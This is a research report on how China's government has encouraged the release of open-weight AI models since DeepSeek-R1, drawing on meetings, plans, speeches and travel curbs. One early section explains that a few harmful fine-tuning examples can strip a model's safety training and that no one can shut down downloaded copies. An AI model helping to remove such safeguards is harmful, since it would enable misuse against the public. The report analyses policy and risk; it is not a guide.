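# Chinese state support for open-weight AI models since DeepSeek-R1

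## Open weights, DeepSeek-R1 and how Beijing makes its views known

Since early 2025 China's leaders have encouraged the country's technology companies to publish their AI models for anyone to download, mostly through meetings, speeches and plans, with little direct subsidy. They became much more vocal after DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released a model named R1 in January 2025 that came close to the best American systems of the time. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) traces official support for open-source AI back at least to the national AI plan of 2017.

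Unlike a subsidy, a model cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded it. Future models may enable catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Whether the Chinese state could still hold back such a model after years of praising openness depends partly on the technology and partly on what official praise means in China.

### Weights, hosted access and open source

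A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned. R1 has 671 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, which changes how it behaves.

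Most people use AI without having such a file. They type into a website or an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers return an answer. With this hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and can monitor, filter or cut off what users do. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, without giving them the file. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the file on a public site such as Hugging Face, a large library of AI models, and users run it wherever they like.

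Full open source goes further than open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places it at the end of a spectrum, where weights, training data and code are all free to download, with no restrictions on use. Most models that people call "open source" fall short of that, and the report lists R1 as open-weight. Chinese officials use one word, *kaiyuan*, for all shared software, but since 2025 they have mostly meant open weights when applying it to large models.

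Open-weight models have practical benefits. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep patient data on site. A university can study the model's internals, which hosted access rarely allows, and a company can adapt it to a language that the developer ignored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that such benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

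### Why nobody can undo a release

If someone shows that a model gives real help with making a pathogen, its developer can switch off hosted access the same day, but it has much weaker options if it has already published the weights.

The developer can delete the file and ask hosting sites to do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier for casual users. But people who have already downloaded the weights still have them, and the developer has no list of who they are. Some will have posted copies elsewhere.

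Tightening the developer's filters does not help when people run the model themselves, because those filters run only on the developer's servers. A hosted service can screen what users type and what the model returns, check who its customers are, and close the accounts of users who misuse it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that such measures work only while the developer controls the interface between user and model. Someone who runs the weights on a private computer has no filter unless they install one, and the developer cannot see what they ask.

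One kind of safeguard is included in the downloaded file. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and that training is part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train them again. According to the research that Tse and colleagues review, a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write the examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens the refusals by accident. Not every attacker needs the skill to do this, since one competent team can remove a model's refusals and repost it for everyone else.

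The largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Some safeguards are also harder to remove than others. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. The protection is still incomplete, because a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. Filtering also has to happen before release, so it cannot fix problems the developer discovers later.

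The developer could also publish a corrected version. On a hosted service everyone would get the fix at once, but people who hold open weights can keep the old file, and those who wanted the dangerous capability have a strong reason to do so. A licence that forbids weapons work has the same weakness, because it restrains only people who obey it or whom someone can identify and sue.

I know of no serious dispute about any of this among the people who write on open-weight risk.

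Developers who publish weights also accept that release is irreversible. Z.AI, a Chinese company with many open-weight releases, co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They state flatly that such models "cannot be retroactively closed". Z.AI gains from openness, so it has little reason to overstate this drawback. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading across borders "irreversibly once weights are released".

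An irreversible release can still be harmless, depending largely on what researchers call marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an equally capable model is already widely available, another adds little risk. Small additions can still add up over many releases, even when each looks acceptable alone. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control (people no longer being able to steer or shut down an AI system) off their list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. That may be right for today's models, but developers have no way to shut down a misbehaving copy of a model once others have downloaded it.

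### DeepSeek and the release of R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that also paid for its research. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general model that drew attention among specialists, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company began with the base version of V3 and trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, rewarding correct final answers and a set format. It showed the model no worked solutions by humans. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, this first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy during training. Its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the company made R1 in several further stages.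 One of these used a separate scoring model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, to discourage harmful output. This safety training works by changing the weights, so anyone who later obtains them can alter its effects.

DeepSeek (2025) said in its release notice that R1 performed on par with o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the work. The licence for its earlier model, V3, had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. DeepSeek also allowed people to train other models on R1's output, and released six smaller models, trained to imitate R1, that need far less computing power. Hosted access to R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output.

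DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.3% on the mathematics test MATH-500 at launch, according to the newsletter item *DeepSeek releases R1, R1-Zero, and six smaller distilled models*. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that the best public closed models had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

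R1 startled investors because it seemed to undercut the assumption that leading AI needed the best chips in the quantities American companies used. The United States had barred the sale of those chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, their main maker, suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Chinese officials also had reason to be surprised, because ChatGPT had convinced them in late 2022 that their country was behind. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes leaders who had loosened regulation to let companies catch up and then gained from R1 a confidence they had lacked.

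Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek succeeded with limited direct state support, if any, and that political recognition came only after V3 had become well known. Premier Li Qiang then invited Liang to a government symposium, and Liang met President Xi Jinping in February 2025. Because DeepSeek was already publishing weights before any leader honoured it, official praise may not have caused the later releases.

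### From a newspaper comment to a binding rule

No single Chinese document sets out the state's position on open weights. Observers piece it together from signals that differ greatly in how much they commit anyone to. Ranked by legal force and precision, from weakest to strongest, they look like this:

| Signal | Who sends it | What it commits the state to |
|---|---|---|
| State media comment | Editors at party or state outlets | Nothing; it suggests that praise is welcome |
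| A leader's meeting | The president or premier, through the guest list | Nothing in writing; it marks a company or field as favoured |
| A leader's speech | The president, premier or another senior figure | A direction for officials to follow, without specific duties |
| A plan | The State Council or a ministry | Goals, sometimes with figures and dates |
| A ministry notice or opinion | One or more ministries | Instructions or encouragement, usually without the force of law |
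| A binding rule | The legislature, the State Council or a ministry | Legal duties that the authorities can enforce |

Four state bodies, all under the authority of the Communist Party, recur in this report. The State Council is China's cabinet, led by the premier. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and tends to advocate growth. The commerce ministry oversees trade, including controls on technology exports. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and online content, and companies must file public generative AI services with it.

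The difference between the last two rows of the table is easy to miss in translation. In a guide for legal researchers, the Library of Congress (2014) advises checking who issued a text as well as its title. In a companion guide, the Library of Congress (2014) explains that binding ministry rules are usually titled "measures" or "provisions", while "notices", "circulars" and "opinions" normally fall outside the law on legislation and should not have legal force. China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) places even binding ministry rules in the last of four tiers, below the constitution, national laws and the State Council's regulations.

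According to course slides from the University of Würzburg, officials treat informal directives as law even though formally they are not. The slides class directives as grey if they are vague and leave room for experiment, black if they say clearly what people may do, and red if they say clearly what people may not do. Encouragement to publish weights is grey or black, and an order to stop would be red.

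A weak signal from Beijing can also prompt large local targets. In mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan called "AI+", the national campaign to spread AI through the economy, a "policy meme" because it was still a rallying cry, with no division of tasks among ministries. Liaoning province had nonetheless responded by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Officials also apply some pressure without publishing anything. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports and that provincial officials screened the company's would-be investors, in the same months that national leaders were celebrating the firm.

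The 2023 rules for generative AI are the most formal example of this system. In April the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no developer could do. Scholars objected publicly and companies lobbied privately. The final *Interim Measures*, issued in July, were milder, and the NDRC signed second, ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan read the order of signatures as a rough gauge of influence, and in this case as a sign that growth was becoming a higher priority relative to control. The change took about three months, so official positions in this field can shift quickly, at least towards leniency.

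### Two claims about irreversibility

Arguments about China's open-weight policy often conflate two claims. The first is that a single release is irreversible, because neither the developer nor the state can get a model's weights back once they are published. The technical case for this claim is strong.

The second claim is that the Chinese state, having endorsed openness, can no longer make companies withhold a later model, or could do so only with much more difficulty than if it had stayed silent. The first claim does not establish the second. R1 will stay public whatever Beijing decides, but a developer can keep a model whose weights are unreleased on its own servers and offer hosted access or no access at all. Whether the state would insist on that depends on politics, law and commercial interest. Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign of a change of course in December 2025, but thought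 that a major accident or security threat could lead the government to restrict open weights quickly.

A change of policy can restrict only models that developers have not yet published. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If that gap holds, Beijing would have about four months to act after a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, before open-weight models catch up.

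## Official meetings and praise for DeepSeek

Whether Beijing would use those four months depends partly on how far its leaders have already committed to open-weight AI. The most visible evidence is from early 2025, when the premier and then the president invited Liang Wenfeng to meetings, and officials praised DeepSeek by name.

### The premier's symposium, 20 January 2025

Each January the premier asks a small group of outsiders to comment on the draft Government Work Report, which sets the year's economic goals and goes to the legislature in March. Premier Li Qiang held the 2025 session on the afternoon of 20 January. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was one of nine guests who spoke, according to the state television report translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest*. The others included a banker, two robotics specialists, a librarian, a hospital's deputy director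 and a champion gymnast. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025), published by the government of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its offices, includes a picture of Liang speaking.

DeepSeek had released R1 at about noon the same day. Li's staff must have drawn up the guest list before the release, so the invitation cannot have been a reward for it. The Hangzhou officials called one of DeepSeek's earlier models "open-source", so openness may have been part of the appeal, but they emphasized low cost and "homegrown innovation" much more.

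According to the official account, the guests offered views on the economy and the government's work, and Li talked about fiscal policy, monetary policy and the need for new sources of growth. He mentioned technology and innovation in general terms. The account does not mention AI models, open source or what Liang told him.

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025), a newsletter written within days of the meeting, interpreted the invitation as political recognition and warned that such attention is "double-sided". It could bring investment and government contracts, but also closer scrutiny or a "golden share", a small state holding that carries special rights over a company. Even after the invitation, the newsletter considered it "still an open question" how regulators felt about open and closed models.

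The guests from other years are another reason for caution. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, attended the equivalent symposium in January 2024, when Baidu had not released the weights of its leading model. The chief executive of MiniMax, a start-up that had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, attended in January 2026. Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes this guest as only the second from an AI company, after Liang, presumably leaving out Baidu because it is best known for its search engine. The premier seems to want somebody from a prominent technology company each year, and Baidu's closed model did not prevent Li from attending.

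### Xi's symposium, 17 February 2025

Four weeks later, Liang attended a symposium on private enterprise in Beijing, where Xi Jinping gave the main speech. Wang Huning, who chairs the country's top political advisory body, presided. Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also attended, so four of the seven members of the Communist Party's highest committee were present.

Six business leaders spoke: Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, Liu Yonghao of the farming group New Hope, Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor, Wang Xingxing of Unitree Robotics and Lei Jun of Xiaomi. Liang did not speak. He sat in the front row, as did Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent, the founder of the battery maker CATL and the head of a dairy company, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*.

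Xinhua's official report of the meeting, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), names only the six speakers. Liang is known to have attended because state television showed the audience. *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Chinese commentators studied the footage and drew seating charts to work out which companies the leadership favoured most.

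DeepSeek was nineteen months old when the meeting's organisers seated its founder in the same row as the founders of Alibaba and Tencent. This was political favour for both the company and the technology sector around it, and any provincial official watching could conclude that helping DeepSeek was safe and probably wise.

It is much harder to find anything about open weights in Xinhua's English report, which runs to more than a thousand words without using the terms "artificial intelligence" or "open source". Xi spoke about private businesses' problems with expensive loans, late-paying customers (including government bodies), and local officials who impose arbitrary fines and inspections. On technology, he asked companies to "boost independent innovation" and contribute to scientific progress, a request that applies equally to companies that publish nothing.

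Xi also asked companies to improve the "use, management and protection" of their assets, among which he included technology and data. This request leans slightly against publishing model weights, but it was routine advice on running a business. It is very weak evidence of a warning against publishing weights, and Liang's seat at the meeting is about equally weak evidence of an instruction to publish them.

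A fuller text came out six months later. Xinhua's *Xi's article on promoting healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) announced on 15 August that the speech would appear in *Qiushi*, the Party's main journal. The translation in Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025) does not mention AI, DeepSeek or open source, even though DeepSeek was famous around the world by then and the editors had an obvious opportunity to connect Xi with open-source AI. *Qiushi* printed only what it called the "main part" of the speech, so Xi may have mentioned these subjects in a passage that the editors left out.

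Two passages in the longer text are more relevant to DeepSeek. Xi called for capable private companies to lead national research projects and to have more use of the state's research facilities. He also endorsed the principle that "anything not forbidden is permitted", referring to the "negative list" of industries that companies may not enter freely. The state writes that list and can add to it, which limits the reassurance a developer might take from the principle.

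Xi made one promise of permanence in the speech, saying that the Party's basic policies on private business "cannot be changed, and they will not be changed". He had just listed those policies: private companies are an important part of the economy, they should have the same access as state companies to finance and other inputs, they should compete on equal terms, and the law should protect them equally. The government could forbid the release of a dangerous model without breaking any of these, provided that it treated state and private developers alike. Xi also warned in the speech that illegal conduct by any kind of company would face investigation.

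Observers at the time also took the meeting to be about business confidence. *Booming private sector, testament to China's economic potential* (He, 2025), a commentary in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, described foreign observers as seeing a "strong signal" of commitment to the private sector. Gordon quotes Larry Hu, an economist at the investment bank Macquarie, as saying that "Beijing is turning more pro-business as the trade war 2.0 looms." Consumer spending was weak, the property market was in trouble, and the United States had just imposed a new 10% tariff on Chinese goods, so the government had several reasons to please entrepreneurs that month, regardless of its views on open-weight models.

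The official steps that accompanied the symposium had the same focus. China's highest court published six model cases on protecting companies' reputations, and the legislature's leaders scheduled a further review of a draft law on the private economy. When Chinese leaders want a meeting to lead to something binding, they accompany it with something like a draft law, and no comparable measure on open weights accompanied this symposium.

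### Jack Ma's fall and return

Jack Ma's presence in the front row surprised many viewers. He had been China's best-known entrepreneur until October 2020, when he publicly criticised the country's financial regulators. Ten days later, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was to begin. A wider crackdown on technology companies followed, and Ma largely disappeared from public view.

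Xi had held two similar symposiums before that crackdown was fully under way. The comparison below relies mainly on Geopolitechs' account.

| Date | Who spoke | Circumstances | Xi's message | What accompanied or followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2018 | Ten private entrepreneurs | Public talk of private business giving way to the state; trade conflict with the United States | Private entrepreneurs are "our own people" | Large tax cuts in 2019 and more credit for small companies |
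| 21 July 2020 | Seven business figures, some from state or foreign companies | The pandemic slump | Protecting businesses protects the economy's productive capacity | Relief on rents, loans and social security payments; in November, the halt to Ant's listing |
| 17 February 2025 | Six private entrepreneurs | Weak demand at home and new American tariffs | Basic policies "cannot and will not be changed" | Further review of a draft law on the private economy |

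In 2018 Xi gave entrepreneurs assurances much like those of 2025, telling them that the standing of private business and the policies supporting it had not changed. His government delivered some of what he promised, including the tax cuts, but in 2020 it stopped Ant's listing. This did not contradict the assurances, because officials had promised to support private business in general and had never promised to leave any particular company or practice alone.

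Xi has made a broad promise to private business on camera at least twice, but neither of the early 2025 meetings produced a promise about open weights. Such a promise would be narrower, and so perhaps harder to get around.

The Ant case is an imperfect guide to what would happen with a dangerous model. Ant needed official approval to list its shares, and regulators had a fixed deadline to act, whereas a developer can upload weights at any time. Ma had also provoked the regulators personally, which a developer about to release a dangerous model may not have done.

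The crackdown also hurt relations between Xi and private business, which Gordon describes as having soured for five years. Analysts called the February meeting a "symbolic" end to the campaign, although officials had stopped most of it years before. Investors were pleased, and by 18 February Alibaba's shares had risen more than 55% since the start of the year. After working so hard to win back its technology companies, Beijing might hesitate to alarm them again. That would give it reason to introduce restraints carefully, with some warning to the companies, and perhaps later than it should, but I don't think it would leave Beijing unable to act.

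### Praise during the March 2025 legislative session

Officials began to praise DeepSeek's openness explicitly in March, when China's legislature held its annual session. On 4 March a reporter asked the session's spokesman, Lou Qinjian, about China's progress in AI. Lou called the achievements of DeepSeek's young team "commendable", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He added that the company "adheres to an open-source approach" and "contributes Chinese wisdom" by helping AI spread around the world.

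Of all the official remarks from these months, Lou's best supports the view that Beijing has endorsed open weights. He was speaking for a national institution at a televised press conference, and he presented openness as a virtue and as typically Chinese. State media repeated the point the same day, for example in Global Times' *Rise of DeepSeek, other companies demonstrates innovation and inclusivity* (2025).

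Still, a session spokesman briefs the press and does not set technology policy. Lou described what DeepSeek had already done and made no commitment about later models. *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach* (Fan, 2025) reports that he also called it undeniable that AI brings "some unknown risks and challenges", and said that the government attached great importance to preventing them.

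Lou then said that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security", probably referring to foreign governments that distrust Chinese technology. If Beijing later blocked the release of a Chinese model on security grounds, critics could quote this statement. That would be embarrassing, but governments often tolerate such embarrassment, and officials could cite Lou's mention of unknown risks in reply.

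Three days later the state broadcaster CGTN asked Foreign Minister Wang Yi about DeepSeek and technological competition with the United States (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press*, 2025). Wang listed national achievements, beginning with atomic bombs, missiles and satellites, going on to space missions, 5G and quantum computing, and ending with DeepSeek. He was defiant about American export controls, saying "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough".

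Wang also said that science should be "shared by all" and that China was ready to share "the fruits of our innovation" with more countries. He mentioned an international initiative on open science, but not open source or model weights. China could share AI without publishing a model, for example by training foreign engineers or selling cheap hosted access. Nor has China shared everything on Wang's list, which starts with the atomic bomb. DeepSeek's inclusion shows how proud the government is of the company, but not how freely it wants the technology to spread.

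Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company 360 Group and a participant in the annual meetings, credited DeepSeek's open-source strategy with helping to turn China from a follower in AI into a leader, according to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*. China Daily (2025) reported that discussions at the meetings also covered the misuse of AI and included calls for better regulation.

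The Party's press has continued to praise DeepSeek. *Beyond Sputnik* (People's Daily Online, July 2026) was still debating the meaning of the "DeepSeek Moment". It accused Western analysts of a "Cold War mentality" for comparing R1 with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. It also ranked AI among China's landmark breakthroughs, alongside 5G and hypersonic systems. China closely guards some of these technologies, as it does some of those on Wang's list.

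### Travel limits on DeepSeek's staff

In March 2025, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information, a technology news site, first reported that some of the staff who developed DeepSeek's models faced travel limits and that the government of Zhejiang province was screening investors. They described DeepSeek's status as "akin to national treasure", their own phrase, which others have since repeated as if it were an official title.

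Later retellings overstate how much is known about who imposed the travel limits. Osawa and Liu's three sources said company executives had imposed them. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had confirmed whether the idea came from DeepSeek's managers or the government, or how many of its roughly 130 employees the limits affected. The executives may have acted on official advice, or may just have wanted to stop rivals from poaching their staff. The screening of investors is better evidence of state control because, in that case, the sources named the provincial government.

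At about the same time, the authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, though they did not ban such trips. Table.Media's *Tech race* (2025), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, attributes the advice to fear that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress.

By May 2026 the state's role was more direct. According to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, government agencies had told certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed official approval to go abroad. Officials chose people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and heads of state companies, but extending this to private companies was unusual. Bloomberg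 relied on anonymous sources, and the companies and the industry ministry did not respond to its questions. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, wrote that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Bloomberg's sources said a key goal of the travel rules was to prevent technology leaks. The government had recently demanded that the American company Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. The sources may not have linked the rules to that dispute, but both involved the loss of Chinese talent and technology to foreigners.

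A government can consistently let anyone download a model while restricting the travel of its makers, who could build a better one. The weights contain little of what the makers know, such as which experiments failed, how they prepared the data and what they plan to try next. A competitor would pay well for that knowledge.

If the reports are right, the state tightened its control over DeepSeek's staff despite more than a year of official praise for the company. Officials who can decide whether a researcher travels to a conference could probably also influence a planned release. So far, though, they seem to have worried about losing an advantage to foreign competitors rather than about models helping someone build a weapon, and none of these reports mentions any limit on publishing weights.

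## Open source in national plans, speeches and risk warnings

The reported travel rules reached AI researchers through private instructions, but China's leaders have talked about open source publicly and often, starting long before R1. The phrase "open source and openness", which Xi Jinping used in 2026, comes from a 2017 State Council plan. Since R1, officials have applied it to much more powerful software and given it a larger place in foreign policy. They have also warned with increasing urgency that people could lose control of AI, sometimes in the same speech or essay that promotes open source.

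Six passages on openness are set out below, with whatever the drafters attached to the praise.

| Date | Text and rank | Wording on openness | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan (State Council plan) | "Open source and openness", one of four basic principles | No duty or exemption for anyone releasing a model |
| March 2021 | Five-year plan for 2021–2025 (approved by the legislature) | Support for open-source communities; encouragement to companies to open their source code | A promise of better legal rules for open source |
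| March 2025 | Government work report (premier's annual report to the legislature) | Support for the wide use of large models | Nothing specific to open weights |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan (diplomatic plan) | "Free flow of non-sensitive technical resources" | Security guidelines for open-source communities |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions (State Council opinion) | Support for communities that pool models, tools and datasets | Academic credit for open-source work |
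| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai (leader's speech) | "Encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | No duty; training places and other aid for developing countries |

### An old phrase with a new meaning

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the drafters of the 2017 plan could not have had large language models in mind. Google researchers had only just published the paper that made such models possible. "Open source and openness" (*kaiyuan kaifang*) then meant sharing software and exchanging technical advances between industries. Under the same heading, the plan called for civilian and military researchers to use each other's results, so the drafters almost certainly did not mean that all research should be published.

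The five-year plan for 2021–2025 was the first to mention open source. Its drafters were more practical than those of 2017 and encouraged companies to open-source hardware designs as well as code. They wrote it almost two years before ChatGPT's release and were still referring to software in general.

Much of this early support was a precaution against American sanctions. Chinese programmers relied on tools and websites owned by American companies, and the newsletter China Policy has collected warnings about this from people close to the government. In 2019 Zhao Guangli, a science journalist, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that Meta and Google had built the two dominant frameworks for developing AI, which meant China did not lead in a core technology. In 2021 Wang Xiaodong, then a department head at a state information centre, argued that Google designed its chips and its framework around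 each other, giving its engineers an advantage that no outsider could match. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from the Berlin think tank MERICS, likewise says that Beijing embraced open source to depend less on foreign technology companies and become self-sufficient sooner.

A government with that motive wants its own operating systems, programming tools and code libraries. It can have all of them without publishing the weights of its most dangerous model, so much of China's long-standing support for open source could continue under limits on model releases.

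In October 2023, before R1, Chinese diplomats issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Meinhardt and colleagues count among the texts promoting open-source AI across borders. The Foreign Ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, gives development and security equal weight and asks countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. The pairing of openness with caution therefore also predates R1, so its appearance in a later text is not a sign that Beijing has begun to have doubts about openness.

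### What officials added after R1

In March 2025, Premier Li Qiang delivered the first government work report since R1's release. He promised support for the wide use of large models and for products such as AI phones and robots, but gave companies no guidance on releasing model weights. Lou Qinjian had praised open source the day before, but the work report is the text that ministries have to carry out.

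Openness became more prominent that July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, Li "emphasised the need for governance and open-source development" and said that the balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus". He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan (Geopolitechs, 2025).

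*Open Source AI Becomes a Strategic Priority*, by the Indian think tank Takshashila, reproduces a translation of the plan's passage on open source. The drafters wanted lower barriers to innovation, less duplicated investment and open-source communities that cross borders. They promised to open up "development resources such as technical and interface documentation", which is much less than releasing the weights of a leading model. They also wanted people to share "foundational resources", which might include weights, but they did not say so.

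The plan also limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources but doesn't define "non-sensitive". If officials decided that a model could help someone build a weapon, they could call its weights sensitive and withhold them without changing the plan. The same passage provides for "open-source compliance systems" and security guidelines, so the plan is evidently meant to regulate open source as well as promote it.

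The US government took a similar position the same week, promising in its own AI Action Plan to create "a supportive environment for open models". It left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer".

Takshashila concluded from the two plans that governments had recognized that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that trying to control foundation models, the large general models on which others build, was pointless. But both governments were writing about models that did not yet exist, and neither gave up the power to restrict them.

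The State Council's August 2025 opinions on the "AI Plus" campaign gave people a stronger personal reason to contribute to open source than the other texts did. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the opinions encouraged academic organisations to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when assessing performance. The State Council also suggested that universities count such work towards students' credits.

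The encouragement is mild and applies to universities, while companies train nearly all of the leading models. In the same document, the State Council set numerical targets for AI use, including more than 70% uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, but none for open releases. Local officials respond eagerly to numerical targets, so they have a stronger reason to promote AI in factories and offices than to encourage developers to release weights. An open model is often the cheapest way to increase AI use, but it does not have to be the newest or most capable.

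Little state funding depends on openness either. MERICS found that the main direct support for model developers in 2025 was local vouchers, which typically covered 20% to 50% of what a start-up spent on buying or renting computing power for training. Shenzhen, the most generous city, offered up to 500 million yuan a year across all companies. MERICS mentions no requirement for recipients to publish the models they train. Meinhardt and colleagues found that some local governments give tailored funds and other help to organisations that work with open-source communities, which is the closest thing to a subsidy for openness in these sources.

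Xi himself called for deeper cooperation on open-source and open technology in *共同开创可持续的美好明天*, a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November (Xi, 2025). He linked it to his proposal for the new international AI organisation and to closing the digital gap between countries. By then Chinese officials were using openness to distinguish China from the United States, with its export controls and closed models. Losing that reputation would be awkward, which probably makes it somewhat harder to reverse the policy than in 2017, when the phrase appeared in a plan that few foreigners read.

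The five-year plan for 2026–2030 came into force in 2026. Its drafters promised to explore two newer kinds of regulation, "sandbox" and "trigger-based" supervision, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a report on the government's approach to AI safety. In a sandbox, companies test products under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. Under trigger-based supervision, regulators step in only when a defined event or risk occurs. This would suit open weights quite well, since officials could permit releases in general and intervene when a model crossed a defined threshold. The passage ifeng quotes sets no such threshold for open models.

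State media are the weakest of these signals and have been the most enthusiastic about open source. *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua article published two days before Xi's Shanghai speech, called open-source AI the common wealth of human society and credited DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen with making AI cheaper for developing countries. Zhang's example of danger was Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software, which the American company Anthropic had kept from the general public. Zhang did not discuss what would happen if a Chinese developer published the weights of a similar model.

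### Domestic platforms, standards and draft laws

The government praises openness abroad while building platforms and institutions at home where it can supervise open source. In 2020 the industry ministry backed Gitee, a Chinese alternative to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the OpenAtom Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Alibaba runs ModelScope, which plays the same role as Hugging Face, a site the authorities block in China.

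The Chinese sites are still much smaller than their foreign counterparts. China Policy puts Gitee at about 14 million users against GitHub's 150 million, and ModelScope at about 170,000 models against more than 2 million on Hugging Face. Beijing encourages Chinese developers to take part in the foreign sites because they can draw on others' work and gain influence by contributing. It has not tried to force them off those sites.

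A voluntary national standard on open-source licences came into force in March 2025. Officials are reviewing another, drafted by Alibaba Cloud, OpenAtom and others, on the technical requirements for platforms that host open models.

Of the measures on open source described so far, only the internet regulator's *Qinglang* ("clear and bright") campaigns carry penalties. They began as drives to clean up online content and now extend to open-source communities. The regulator can penalise hosts that fail to verify users' identities, maintain emergency procedures or remove problematic models promptly. This restricts what people may share and lets officials take a model down from a Chinese site, but it doesn't affect copies on foreign sites.

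These institutions could also make restraint harder, because people's careers now depend on open source. OpenAtom's chair, Xie Shaofeng, spent two decades at the industry ministry and calls open source "the cornerstone of the digital economy". The foundation's founders include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Such people would probably resist a general retreat from openness, but most of what they oversee is ordinary software. A ban on releasing one dangerous model would not affect openEuler, an operating system that OpenAtom and Huawei support and that accounted for 57.3% of new server systems installed in China in 2025.

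Legal scholars have proposed more favourable treatment for open-source developers than any ministry has. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has published several versions of a model AI law that would exempt people from liability if they supply free, open-source components and clearly state their functions and risks. Those who offer a whole AI system on the same terms could have their liability reduced or removed if they showed they had a sound compliance system. A competing draft from a group led by Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, would also lighten the duties of open-source developers.

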